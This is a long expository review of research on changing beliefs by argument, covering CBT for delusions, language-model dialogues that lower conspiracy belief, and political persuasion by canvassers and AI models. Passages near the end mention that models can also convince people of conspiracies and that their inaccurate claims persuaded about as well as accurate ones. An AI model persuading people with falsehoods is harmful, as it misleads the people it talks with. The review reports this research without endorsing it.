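A delusion can become less preoccupying or less distressing even if the person remains convinced of it. Martin might still be certain that his neighbours spy on him but think about it once a day instead of every hour. Or he might decide that they are nosy but harmless, and he would then be less distressed because he had changed a different belief, about what they intend. *Reducing Delusional Conviction through a Cognitive-Based Group Training Game* describes a questionnaire on which people rate distress, preoccupation and conviction separately for each of 21 beliefs.

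Most of the trials that Mehl and colleagues combined used a total score that mixes aspects of delusions such as conviction and distress. The modest advantage they found at the end of therapy may therefore reflect less distress rather than weaker conviction. Garety and colleagues scored conviction and distress separately and found that SlowMo reduced both. At week 12 its advantage was 0.50 standard deviations for distress and 0.31 for conviction, and by week 24 it was 0.43 for each.

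Delusions and emotional problems don't always improve together. In the Feeling Safe trial, therapy reduced conviction more than befriending did at six months, but it didn't reduce depression or suicidal thoughts more. *Efficacy of an emotion-oriented cognitive behavior therapy for delusions (CBTd-E)* (2026) describes a German trial in which 94 patients either received 25 sessions of therapy aimed at their emotions and their beliefs about themselves, or waited. Those who had therapy worried less, slept better and had higher self-esteem, but their delusions weren't reliably milder. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a real benefit. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a delusion will fade once its supposed emotional causes do.

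### Whom can argument reach?

Researchers measure belief flexibility by asking a patient about his own delusion. *Cognitive Mechanisms of Change in Delusions* describes an interview in which they first discuss the patient's evidence, then ask whether he could be mistaken. They also ask how he would react to an imaginary event that contradicted the delusion. For Martin, this might be learning that the house next door had stood empty for a year. *Targeting reasoning biases in delusions* explains that a patient counts as flexible if he would drop the belief or become less sure of it, and as inflexible if he would ignore the event or call it irrelevant.

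Several studies, including Chadwick and Lowe's, have found that patients who show some flexibility at the start improve more with CBT. This suggests that argument can help people who already have some doubt, but Ward and Garety note that flexibility also predicts a better response to medication, which involves no argument. Flexibility may therefore indicate that a delusion is already weakening, or is milder to begin with, and will respond to many kinds of help.

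To show that flexibility makes patients more responsive to argument in particular, researchers would need to find that it increases the *difference* in benefit between CBT and another treatment. The evidence that any patient characteristic does this is weak. Garety and colleagues found none that clearly changed the benefit of SlowMo. *Treatment effect modifiers of cognitive behaviour therapy in people with psychosis* (Varese, Sudell and colleagues, 2025) combined individual patients' data from many trials, including 2,870 people in comparisons with usual care. It found no reliable sign that age, severity of symptoms, length of illness or number of sessions changed the benefit of CBT. However, it measured psychotic symptoms overall and didn't examine belief flexibility.

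There is also a problem with treating flexibility as the reason people recover. After six months of Feeling Safe, patients' average conviction was 49%, and their average rating of the possibility that they were mistaken was 48%. These look like two ways of asking the same question, so it is not surprising that the possibility rating statistically accounted for 94% of the programme's extra effect on conviction.

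Patients who are almost completely certain may need a different approach. Jenner, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Learning How to Improve the Treatment of Persecutory Delusions*, identified 14 patients in the Feeling Safe trial whose average conviction was 98% at the start and still 91% six months later. They then used patients' initial ratings to pick out 15 people in the befriending group who would probably have responded just as poorly to Feeling Safe. With befriending, their conviction fell from 99% to 76%.

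This comparison probably makes befriending look better than it was. Jenner and colleagues could see who had failed to improve with Feeling Safe, but could only guess who would have failed among the people who never received it. Their statistical model gave the 15 patients it placed in that group an average probability of just 56% of belonging there. High conviction didn't rule out success with Feeling Safe, since average conviction fell from 91% to 17% in another nine patients who received it.

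Jenner and colleagues suggest testing whether patients who are very certain of their delusions do better with a period of befriending before therapy. Martin might be more willing to discuss the voice through the wall with someone he had come to trust. Relationships outside therapy may matter too. Ward and Garety cite a study in which people with psychosis who had a carer were nearly three times as likely to show some flexibility about their delusions, and five times as likely if the relationship was relatively free of criticism and hostility. Such support may help people admit doubt, but people who can admit doubt may also be easier to stay on good terms with.

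## Can argument weaken belief in conspiracy theories?

A conspiracy theory explains an event as the secret work of powerful people. In experiments published since 2024, conversations of about ten minutes with a language model made many believers less sure of such theories. There were two reasons to expect argument to fail. Believers can dismiss contrary evidence as planted by the conspirators. Many psychologists have also argued that people believe these theories to satisfy a need for control, certainty or uniqueness, or because the belief ties them to a group.

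### The first experiments

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier debunking had been too general. Committed believers often know a lot about their theory, and people can believe the same theory for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal may miss the evidence that convinced a particular person.

In their two experiments, American adults described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model made by OpenAI, summarised the theory in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Those who rated it at least 50 then had a three-round conversation, which took 8.4 minutes on average. About 60% of them, chosen at random, discussed their theory with the model, which was given their reasons and rating and instructed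 to change their minds. The others discussed the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. Then everyone rated the same sentence again.

Suppose a woman thinks the moon landings were staged because the flag seems to wave where there is no wind. The model might explain that a horizontal rod held the flag out, and that thousands of people would have had to keep the secret for over fifty years. (Both points come from real conversations in a later study.) If she offered other evidence, the model would address that next.

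Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20%. It fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than among the controls in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below 50, compared with 2% of the controls. Average belief among those who discussed their theory had hardly changed 10 days and two months after the conversation.

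The conversations also slightly weakened belief in other conspiracy theories. Participants in the first experiment had rated 15 well-known theories beforehand. Their belief in the ones they had accepted fell by 9.4 points if they had discussed their own theory with the model, and by 3.3 points if they hadn't. In the second experiment, people who had discussed their theory were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted it. They weren't reliably less willing to join a protest supporting it, but few people had been willing to begin with.

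A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading. A few participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments. The model didn't reliably lower their belief, but there were too few of these participants to support a firm conclusion.

### Errors in the data

In June 2026, *Science*, which had published the article, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about possible problems while a journal investigates. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had not applied the rules for screening participants as the article described. A mistake in merging code had also added stray rows to the public dataset, which made some of the published numbers hard for others to reproduce. The researchers sent the journal a corrected analysis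 and reported that its results matched the original ones in direction, statistical significance and approximate size.

In September 2026, Costello and colleagues deposited the corrected data in a public archive. In these data, 748 people passed the screening in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The primary analyses cover the 2,044 who rated their belief both before and after the conversation; the original article reported 2,190. In the corrected summary, belief still fell by about 20%, and the fall lasted two months. *Science* doesn't seem to have published a correction notice by early December 2026. The more detailed figures above come from the original article, so their corrected values may differ slightly.

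The errors are a reason to doubt the exact figures, but probably not the main result. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who co-wrote the 2010 study that made the backfire effect famous. He said he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Other researchers have since found similar effects with new participants and different models.

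### Removing one ingredient at a time

The original experiments couldn't show why the conversations worked. People might have deferred to a machine they thought was neutral, enjoyed being listened to, or given in to the length of its answers. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations by changing one feature of the procedure at a time. Its first study included 1,290 believers, whose confidence initially averaged 82.

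| Version of the procedure | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| The model informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| The model's answers are half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the model will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The rated sentence leaves out the participant's evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rate their belief before giving their evidence | 10.3 |
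| The model may not use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard dialogue. In it, the model still told people their theory was false, but mostly used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. For example, it might ask someone with a theory about the 9/11 attacks to think of the victims and first responders. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

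This is good evidence that the content of the argument mattered, but the experiment can't show which part mattered because the instruction removed facts, sources and reasoning together. The groups were also too small to reliably detect differences below about six or seven points, which is more than half the effect of the standard dialogue, so friendliness or apparent neutrality may still help a little.

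The second study, with 903 believers and a newer model, GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was needed to reduce belief. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard dialogue and by 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated topic. A third group received a single message that answered their stated reasons for believing, with no chance to reply, and their belief fell by 11.8 points. The researchers estimate that the message had about 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%.

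So people became less sure of the theory after they explained why they believed it and read a reply. Most of the persuasion didn't depend on back-and-forth discussion or on people working out the counter-argument themselves.

In the first study, the researchers also asked people why they had or hadn't found the model persuasive. Those who had changed their ratings mostly mentioned facts and logic that addressed their own claims. People often misjudge what changed their minds, as the shoppers with the stockings did, but these participants' explanations agree with the experiment's results.

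### Beliefs that matter to people

Someone may believe a conspiracy theory without caring much about it. Few people today, for example, have much at stake in the question of who shot John F. Kennedy. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that his assassination was the most common topic in the original experiments, chosen by about 15% of participants.

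Researchers have therefore looked separately at people who called their theory important to how they understand the world. In the original article, among those who gave the highest rating for importance, the dialogue lowered belief by only 5.8 points more than the control conversation did (plausible range 0.3 to 11.4). In the first study of *Just the Facts*, belief fell by an average of 8.0 points among the 320 people in the seven versions with evidence who rated their theory very or extremely important. In the second study, the standard dialogue lowered belief more than an unrelated chat did, by 9.8 points for people with such beliefs and 14.7 for everyone else, but the gap between the two groups could be due to chance.

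People seem to give up less of a belief when they care about it, but they still give up some. This fits better with Flores's view that a motive can mask someone's ability to respond to evidence without removing it than with the idea that argument can't persuade conspiracy believers.

The dialogue also weakened belief in people whose friends shared it. *Just the Facts* asked participants whether people close to them had said they agreed with the theory. Among the quarter with the most agreement around them, the dialogue lowered belief by 7.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. But participants rated their belief privately on a screen, and the woman who met most of her friends through the moon-landing theory may find it much easier to lower a rating than to tell them she has doubts.

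Believers can also protect a theory by distrusting whoever argues against it. Consistent with this, when Costello and colleagues combined the second study with the two original experiments, they found that the dialogue's effect grew by about two points for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. Even people with fairly low trust lowered their ratings by almost 11 points more than controls. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people find a model less persuasive when they think it is politically biased, so believers who see the model as biased would have an excuse to ignore it.

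### Does it matter who seems to be talking?

If the effect depended on the model's reputation as a neutral machine, it should shrink when people think they are talking to a person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some participants they were talking to an AI and others an expert, though a language model wrote all the replies. Among the 506 people who discussed a conspiracy theory, belief fell by about 10 points, with no reliable difference between the two descriptions. Of those who expected an expert, 45% clearly thought they were talking to a human, but 21% suspected an AI.

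Ballot and colleagues found that an AI did better when people believed it was human. They recruited 554 people in Britain and the United States who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and had them discuss a conspiracy theory about the disease. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while others believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

| Supposed partner | Extra fall in belief compared with an unrelated chat | Ended below 50 |
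|---|---|---|
| An AI | 7.9 points | 12% |
| A human | 13.8 points | 18% |

Participants also thought the supposed human was more neutral. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of AI, particularly where their health is concerned. However, the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted their partner was human, which may have left a more trusting group.

In both experiments, the supposed human was at least as persuasive as the AI, so a well-informed person might do just as well with the same arguments. But hardly anyone knows enough to discuss the temperature of burning steel with one believer and the Kennedy assassination with the next.

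### New events, old prejudices and elections

Conspiracy theories about very recent events should be harder for a language model to argue against, because nobody has collected the evidence yet. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested the dialogue within days of the attempt to shoot Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 participants) and the fatal shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 participants). It lowered belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points more, respectively, than an unrelated chat did.

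In the Trump experiment, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on facts than usual and more on calls for caution, open questions and recommendations of credible sources. These replies still gave people reasons to be less confident that there was a plot, because an unanswered question about a gunman isn't evidence of one.

Other participants read a list of the known facts, which lowered belief by only about one point more than the unrelated chat did. Facts may have little effect unless someone connects them to what a particular person believes, although the list also lacked the dialogue's arguments.

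The researchers then looked for effects on beliefs about later events. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had been through the first dialogue were less likely to think the truth about it would stay hidden. The Kirk dialogue made no clear difference to beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan. But a month after the dialogue, it did seem to have lowered general belief in conspiracies by about three points.

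Dialogue with an AI can weaken belief even in antisemitic conspiracy theories, which one might expect to be much harder to shift because they are centuries old and closely connected with prejudice. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a report published by the Anti-Defamation League, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 American adults who believed at least one of these theories. A dialogue with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered belief by 13.1 points more than an unrelated chat did. The effect was smaller among the people who endorsed the theories most strongly.

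This study also shows why a standard rebuttal might not address a particular person's reasons for believing. Of the claims participants made in support of the "Great Replacement", a theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations, 60% were each made by only one person.

The dialogue didn't improve opinions of Jews on average. But among the 266 people who started with an unfavourable opinion, it raised favourability by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the unrelated chat. False beliefs may therefore help sustain prejudice as well as result from it.

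Average belief among people who had discussed their theory fell from 82 to 67 during Rabb and colleagues' experiment and had risen only to 70 about a month later. By then, the dialogue's effect relative to the control group had shrunk by roughly half, mostly because the control group's ratings had also fallen.

The effects were smallest for the claim that fraud decided the 2020 American presidential election. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments before the 2024 election with about 1,800 Republicans who believed in such fraud. In the second experiment, a dialogue that answered participants' evidence lowered belief in their own stated claim by 4.4 points more than a chat about cats and dogs did, and belief that fraud had changed the result by 3.6 points more. In the first experiment, tailoring the arguments to each person's values worked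 no better than answering the evidence. Neither approach reliably changed whether participants expected a fair count in 2024.

According to the study's summary, belief fell most among the most convinced participants. But when Hopkins and colleagues used models that let the effect vary freely with starting belief, they found no reliable sign that it did.

In the original experiments, participants who chose to discuss election fraud lowered their ratings by 10.6 points more than controls, but they had been free to pick any theory they found compelling. Hopkins and colleagues recruited only Republicans, at a time when the candidate who had made the fraud claim was running again. Party loyalty is an obvious explanation for the small effect they found, though the experiments didn't test it.

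Not all studies find Republicans so hard to persuade on this subject. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports gains of 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations in confidence in American elections, compared with effects of at most a quarter of a standard deviation in the dialogues about fraud. The gains were still there two weeks later, after the 2024 election.

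*Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, a University of Maryland thesis, reports a small experiment in which 15 people discussed election fraud with the model and 10 discussed music. The median change in belief was zero in both groups. Fifteen people are too few to detect an average fall of four points, and a median of zero doesn't rule out a real effect on a minority.

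### How much should we make of the ratings?

An average fall in belief can include people whose belief didn't fall. In the first study of *Just the Facts*, 1,058 participants in the versions with evidence explained their final rating, and 474 (45%) hadn't lowered it. Of the participants who started above 50, 16.5% ended below 50 after the standard dialogue. In the second study, 23.1% did, compared with 1.5% after an unrelated chat. In both studies, more than three quarters still didn't lean towards disbelief after the standard dialogue.

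Whether this counts as success depends on what we expected. Few people abandon a firm conviction within ten minutes. But if the evidence against the theory that the moon landings were faked is as strong as it seems, a believer whose confidence drops from 90 to 70 is still far too sure. The experiments show that believers respond to evidence, but not that they change their minds as much as the evidence warrants.

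Another reason for caution is that most participants were Americans who take online surveys for money, and hardly any are likely to have been activists who organise their lives around a theory. Costello and colleagues reply that people signed up for the *Just the Facts* study without knowing it concerned conspiracy theories, and that few left once they found out. This makes it unlikely that only unusually open-minded believers took part, but the most committed believers may never join a survey panel.

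It is also possible that many of these beliefs weren't entrenched, because someone who has never heard that a rod held out the flag on the moon has had no counter-evidence to resist. Costello and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that conspiracy theories may survive because people seldom meet good, relevant counter-evidence. However, participants who said they had already heard many arguments against their theory changed their minds about as much as the others. Perhaps those arguments hadn't dealt with their own reasons for believing. Participants who had found the earlier arguments weak did change less.

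Every result also relies on what people reported. The sentence they rated often included their own evidence, so a lower rating might have meant only that they doubted that evidence, such as a claim about the flag, and not the theory itself. But the effect was just as large when the researchers left the evidence out. The researchers asked about intentions and didn't observe what people did, so it is harder to know whether anyone behaved differently afterwards.

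Participants might also have lowered their ratings to please the researchers. To test this, Rabb and colleagues told one group that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, but gave no evidence against it. This made the desired answer obvious, yet belief fell only about four points more than after the unrelated chat. That was less than a third of the dialogue's effect. In *Just the Facts*, telling people beforehand that the model would try to change their minds didn't increase the effect.

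These replies are good but incomplete. Someone who has just read three detailed answers may feel more obliged to concede a few points than someone who has only read that they are wrong. Still, politeness seems unlikely to keep a rating down for two months.

Costello, Pennycook or Rand took part in most of this research, so independent results are especially valuable. Nyhan's two experiments and one by Ballot and colleagues support the original finding. Ballot and colleagues used a different model and people with a more personal stake in the subject. With a partner identified as an AI, they found an effect about half as large as in the first original experiment. For beliefs that matter to people, a fall of 5 to 10 points is probably a better guess than 15.

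### Compared with CBT

Much like a thought record, the procedure begins with the person's own belief, rating and evidence. The believer then gets another explanation for something she had noticed, as Ruth did when she realised that her director marks up everybody's drafts. Someone who thinks the moon landings were faked, for example, doesn't have to deny that the flag looked as if it was waving.

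After that, a CBT therapist mostly asks questions, while the model mostly provides information, averaging over 1,200 words per conversation in the standard version of *Just the Facts*. Providing information makes sense because few people who doubt the moon landings know the relevant engineering.

Feelings may matter less too. In *Just the Facts*, dialogues in which the model built more rapport didn't produce larger changes, and a version with much less rapport-building worked just as well. By contrast, in the trial by Liu and colleagues, putting sympathy before the questions weakened negative thoughts more. Someone with a theory about Kennedy can usually go straight to the facts, but someone who thinks "I'm incompetent" is usually in distress and may need comfort before she can consider the evidence.

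The debunking dialogue has no equivalent of a behavioural experiment. Ruth could ask her director a question and see how he reacted, but someone who believes the 1969 moon landing was staged can't go back and watch it happen. She has to trust most of the model's claims or check its sources. This reliance also allows a model to promote a false theory, as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports.

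Unlike cognitive behavioural therapy, a conversation with an AI model about a conspiracy theory involves no homework, so people get little practice in questioning their own beliefs. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that such conversations lowered belief in false claims, but left people no better in the long run at telling true claims from false ones by themselves. For example, learning that a rod held out the flag on the Moon shows someone what is wrong with one argument that the landing was faked, but doesn't by itself teach them to assess other claims.

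The model also doesn't help with whatever else keeps the belief going. A therapist treating Martin's fear of his neighbours would ask how he sleeps and whom he talks to. The woman's conversation with the model doesn't cover what would happen to her friendships if she stopped believing that the landings were staged, or help her plan what to tell her friends.

Finally, a client comes to therapy because her belief is making her miserable, whereas the participants in these experiments talked to the model because it was part of a paid survey. Costello and colleagues doubt that many entrenched believers would otherwise choose to talk to it. They suggest reaching people where they already look for information, for example by answering an internet search about a conspiracy theory with a tailored summary of the evidence.

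## Can argument move political and moral convictions?

Political convictions usually combine beliefs about facts with judgements about what matters. Two people can agree about whether the death penalty deters murder and still disagree about whether to have it, because one thinks murderers deserve to die and the other thinks no state should kill. Political convictions also show other people which side someone is on. A man who has opposed rent control since he was a student may not feel strongly about the housing supply, but his friends would notice if he changed his mind.

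Facts can't settle a value judgement, but argument can test whether someone applies it consistently. Ruth faced this kind of argument when she considered whether she would call a colleague incompetent for making two errors in forty pages.

### Beliefs as signs of loyalty

The legal scholar Dan Kahan thinks people tend to interpret evidence in whatever way keeps them in good standing with their group. He calls this identity-protective cognition. One voter's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but in some towns he could lose friends or customers if he disagreed with his neighbours. So it may be in his interest to believe what they believe, whether or not it is true.

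In their best-known experiment, Kahan and his colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of results to interpret. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. So 75% of those who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't. An easy mistake is to compare only 223 with 107 and conclude that the cream works. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime figures from cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns.

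People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem whatever their politics. On the handgun problem, their skill helped them mainly when the right answer supported their political side. Kahan concluded that they had used their skill to look for faults in unwelcome results.

If so, teaching people to reason better could make them more partisan. But in 2023 Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. The two sides in the original study might also have read the table differently because of their prior beliefs rather than group loyalty, since anyone should look harder at a claim they find surprising.

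There is better evidence that people take their opinions from their political side. Voters often adopt the positions of a party they already prefer, as Kalla and Broockman (2019) point out in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the model defended views that most academic economists share, yet it persuaded people less when they thought it was biased. Neither finding shows that loyalty is the cause, because a voter with little time for politics may reasonably rely on a party she trusts and discount a source she doesn't.

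### When both sides move together

Coppock (2022) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that party loyalty rarely stops people being persuaded by an argument for the other party's position, or makes them react against it. In a series of randomised experiments, he finds that people on both sides change their views in the direction of the information, and by about the same amount. In some of these experiments, people read newspaper opinion pieces, including one in favour of a flat tax, under which everyone pays the same rate. Yale Alumni Magazine reports that the pieces persuaded both Democrats and Republicans, and that the effect was only slightly weaker 30 days later.

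People who look only at the disagreement between groups can easily mistake this kind of change for stubbornness. Suppose Republicans rate a flat tax at 60 out of 100 on average and Democrats rate it at 40. If an article raises both averages by five points, the parties are still 20 points apart and most Democrats still oppose the tax.

Coppock says the common view that people reason against information they dislike rests on "weak research designs", according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Don't argue. Just talk data*. In the 1979 death penalty experiment, for example, every participant read both studies, so the researchers couldn't compare them with people who had read nothing. Researchers have also repeatedly failed to reproduce the backfire effect, which fits his conclusion.

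However, moving in parallel doesn't show that people weigh evidence well, because both sides might give an argument far too little weight. Loyalty could also have determined their initial views, even if it had little effect on how they responded to one article.

### Correcting a fact without changing a vote

In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues tested whether correcting a politician's false claims also changes people's opinion of the politician. During the 2016 American presidential campaign, participants read a claim from Donald Trump's convention speech that suggested crime was getting much worse. Some then read a fact-check with official figures showing that crime had fallen over the long term. The correction made people's beliefs about crime more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but hardly changed their opinion of him. A second experiment,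 on claims he made about jobs in a televised debate, had a similar result.

Loyalty may sometimes explain this, but a woman who supports a candidate because of his position on abortion still has all her reasons when she learns that he was wrong about crime. The correction should matter more to someone who chose him for his position on crime, or because she thought he was unusually honest. A conviction based on several reasons can survive the loss of one, and we can't tell whether keeping it is unreasonable without knowing how much the person relied on the reason she lost.

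Similarly, the dialogues about election fraud slightly lowered Republicans' belief in past fraud without reliably changing whether they expected a fair count next time.

### Deep canvassing

Deep canvassing is an attempt to change political attitudes through a longer conversation, usually on the doorstep. The canvasser listens without judging, and both people tell stories from their own lives. The method became famous through a 2014 article in *Science*, which reported that a short conversation could have a lasting effect on opinions about gay marriage. The journal retracted the article after its first author admitted to falsifying some details. Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) describes how David Broockman and Joshua Kalla discovered the problems while trying to repeat the study, then ran their own experiment and found that such conversations could work.

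Their canvassers went to voters' homes in Miami, where the county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people. A conversation took about ten minutes and went like this:

1. The canvasser knocks unannounced, mentions that the voter may have to decide whether to keep the law, and asks what they think and why.
2. The canvasser shows a video with arguments on both sides and explains what "transgender" means.
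3. The canvasser asks about a time when other people judged the voter for being different.
4. The canvasser encourages the voter to see a likeness between this experience and what transgender people go through.
5. The canvasser asks whether the conversation has changed the voter's mind, and why.

To measure the effect, Broockman and Kalla first recruited 1,825 voters to an online survey that seemed unrelated to canvassing. They randomly assigned half to the conversation above and half to one about recycling. Over three months, they sent further surveys to the 501 people who had come to the door, hiding the relevant questions among dozens of others. This made people unlikely to answer just to please the canvasser.

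The conversation made people feel about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a 100-point scale, and they were still more accepting three months later. It worked for both Democrats and Republicans. The effect on support for the law is less certain, because it appeared only after the first two surveys, when the researchers added a definition of "transgender" to the question. They had a sensible reason for this, and registered their plan before the next survey. Watching an advertisement attacking such laws lowered support whether or not people had had the conversation, but support remained higher among those who had.

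### Which part of the conversation matters?

The Miami voters heard arguments as well as stories, so the original experiment couldn't show which had persuaded them. In 2018 Kalla and Broockman separated the two in conversations about immigrants living in the United States without permission. In the full version, canvassers talked about immigrants they knew and asked voters about a time someone had shown them compassion when they needed it. In the shorter version, canvassers left out the stories but still corrected misconceptions and argued for more welcoming policies. A third group of voters had a brief chat about something else.

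The table gives the results of this experiment, the Miami one and two more about transgender people. Effects are in standard deviations, averaged over all the follow-up surveys.

| Conversation | Topic | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Personal stories, a video and arguments (Miami) | Transgender people | 0.16 |
| Personal stories and arguments | Immigrants | 0.08 |
| Arguments only | Immigrants | 0.02 |
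| Personal stories, a video story and arguments | Transgender people | 0.08 |
| A video story and arguments | Transgender people | 0.08 |
| Personal stories and arguments, by phone | Transgender people | 0.04 |

The effect of arguments alone could easily have been chance, and it was reliably smaller than the effect of the full version. Even the full version changed few minds. On average, voters strongly supported 33% of the welcoming policies after it, compared with 29% in the group that had discussed something else. (These figures include people who answered the door but soon ended the conversation, so the effect on those who stayed was somewhat larger.)

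The shorter version lasted 5 minutes on average and the full one 11, so voters also received less attention. Kalla and Broockman reply that longer conversations didn't work better in an experiment they ran in four other cities in 2016. In that experiment, some voters just watched and discussed a video in which a transgender woman described how a restaurant manager had tried to make her use the men's toilets. This approach worked about as well as a conversation in which voters and canvassers also told their own stories. People therefore don't seem to need to tell a story themselves, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from doing so.

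Listening may matter less than canvassers think. In *Listen for a change*, trained canvassers talked by video with 1,485 Americans about immigration. The researchers randomly varied whether the canvasser told a story about an undocumented immigrant and whether they listened carefully and without judgement. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes for at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser but didn't make the story more persuasive. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) came to favour "perspective-getting", in which people hear about the experiences of someone from the other group.

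This complicates the view that deep canvassing is a doorstep version of CBT. Both involve patient, respectful questions, but canvassing may work because of something the canvasser tells the voter.

### Political argument by language models

Experiments with language models seem to show the opposite, because factual argument works better in them than storytelling. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

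When the researchers told a model to be as persuasive as possible, it moved people an average of 8.3 points towards its side on a 100-point scale. When they told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, the average rose to 10.6 points. Instructions to use deep canvassing or moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values) did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Conditions in which models made more factual claims generally produced larger changes, whether or not the claims were accurate.

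Giving the model information about the person beforehand added less than one point. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the success of tailored replies to conspiracy believers, because any model can respond to a person's objections once the conversation starts. Consistent with this, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. In the much smaller experiments reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), neither tailoring nor interaction had a clear advantage. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that written messages alone changed attitudes, even towards a ban on assault weapons.

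Support for a candidate is harder to change. In a *Nature* study summarised in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), Lin and colleagues had 2,306 people talk with a model that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 American election. Those who talked with a model supporting the other side's candidate moved towards that candidate by about two to four points out of 100, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In Canada and Poland, the effect was about ten points. Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality.

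Few of the Americans moved far enough to change how they planned to vote. The effect may have been smaller partly because they already knew so much about Trump. Broockman told The Ringer that people are easier to persuade about things they know less about. This explanation doesn't depend on loyalty, since one more fact should matter less to someone who has already heard hundreds.

### Models against expert persuaders

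People might respond differently to facts from a machine than to facts from a person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by having participants discuss British policies by text with either a model or a human. The researchers offered large cash prizes to the strongest human persuaders.

| Persuader | Average movement towards the persuader's side, in points |
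|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Language models | about 13 |

The models wrote nearly 300 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters. The limits also reduced its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the models' advantage comes from how much information they provide.

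The number of claims can't fully explain persuasion, though. The coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation but were as persuasive as a model that made 12. Across the experiments as a whole, inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, so people may have been responding partly to the impression of a strong case.

The human persuaders said they had relied mainly on personal stories, their partner's values, or open questions and careful listening in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based on facts.

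### Changing minds and getting people to act

People don't always act on a change of attitude, and they can act without changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, using their own names and email addresses. After a conversation with an AI model that supported the petition, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

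The second experiment compared eight strategies. Facts about the issue did most to change attitudes but least to get people to sign, raising the signing rate by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the techniques, including appeals to emotion and help with planning the next step, raised it by 23.7 points. Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. So a signature is poor evidence that someone has changed their mind, because the model may only have got a sympathiser to act.

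### Stories or evidence?

The canvassing results may be compatible with the others if stories change how people feel about a group, while evidence changes what they think is true. The conspiracy experiments support the claim about evidence, since dialogues without evidence or reasoning had about a third of the usual effect. The claim about stories is less secure, because canvassers' stories changed opinions about immigration policy as well as prejudice, and facts from models also changed policy opinions.

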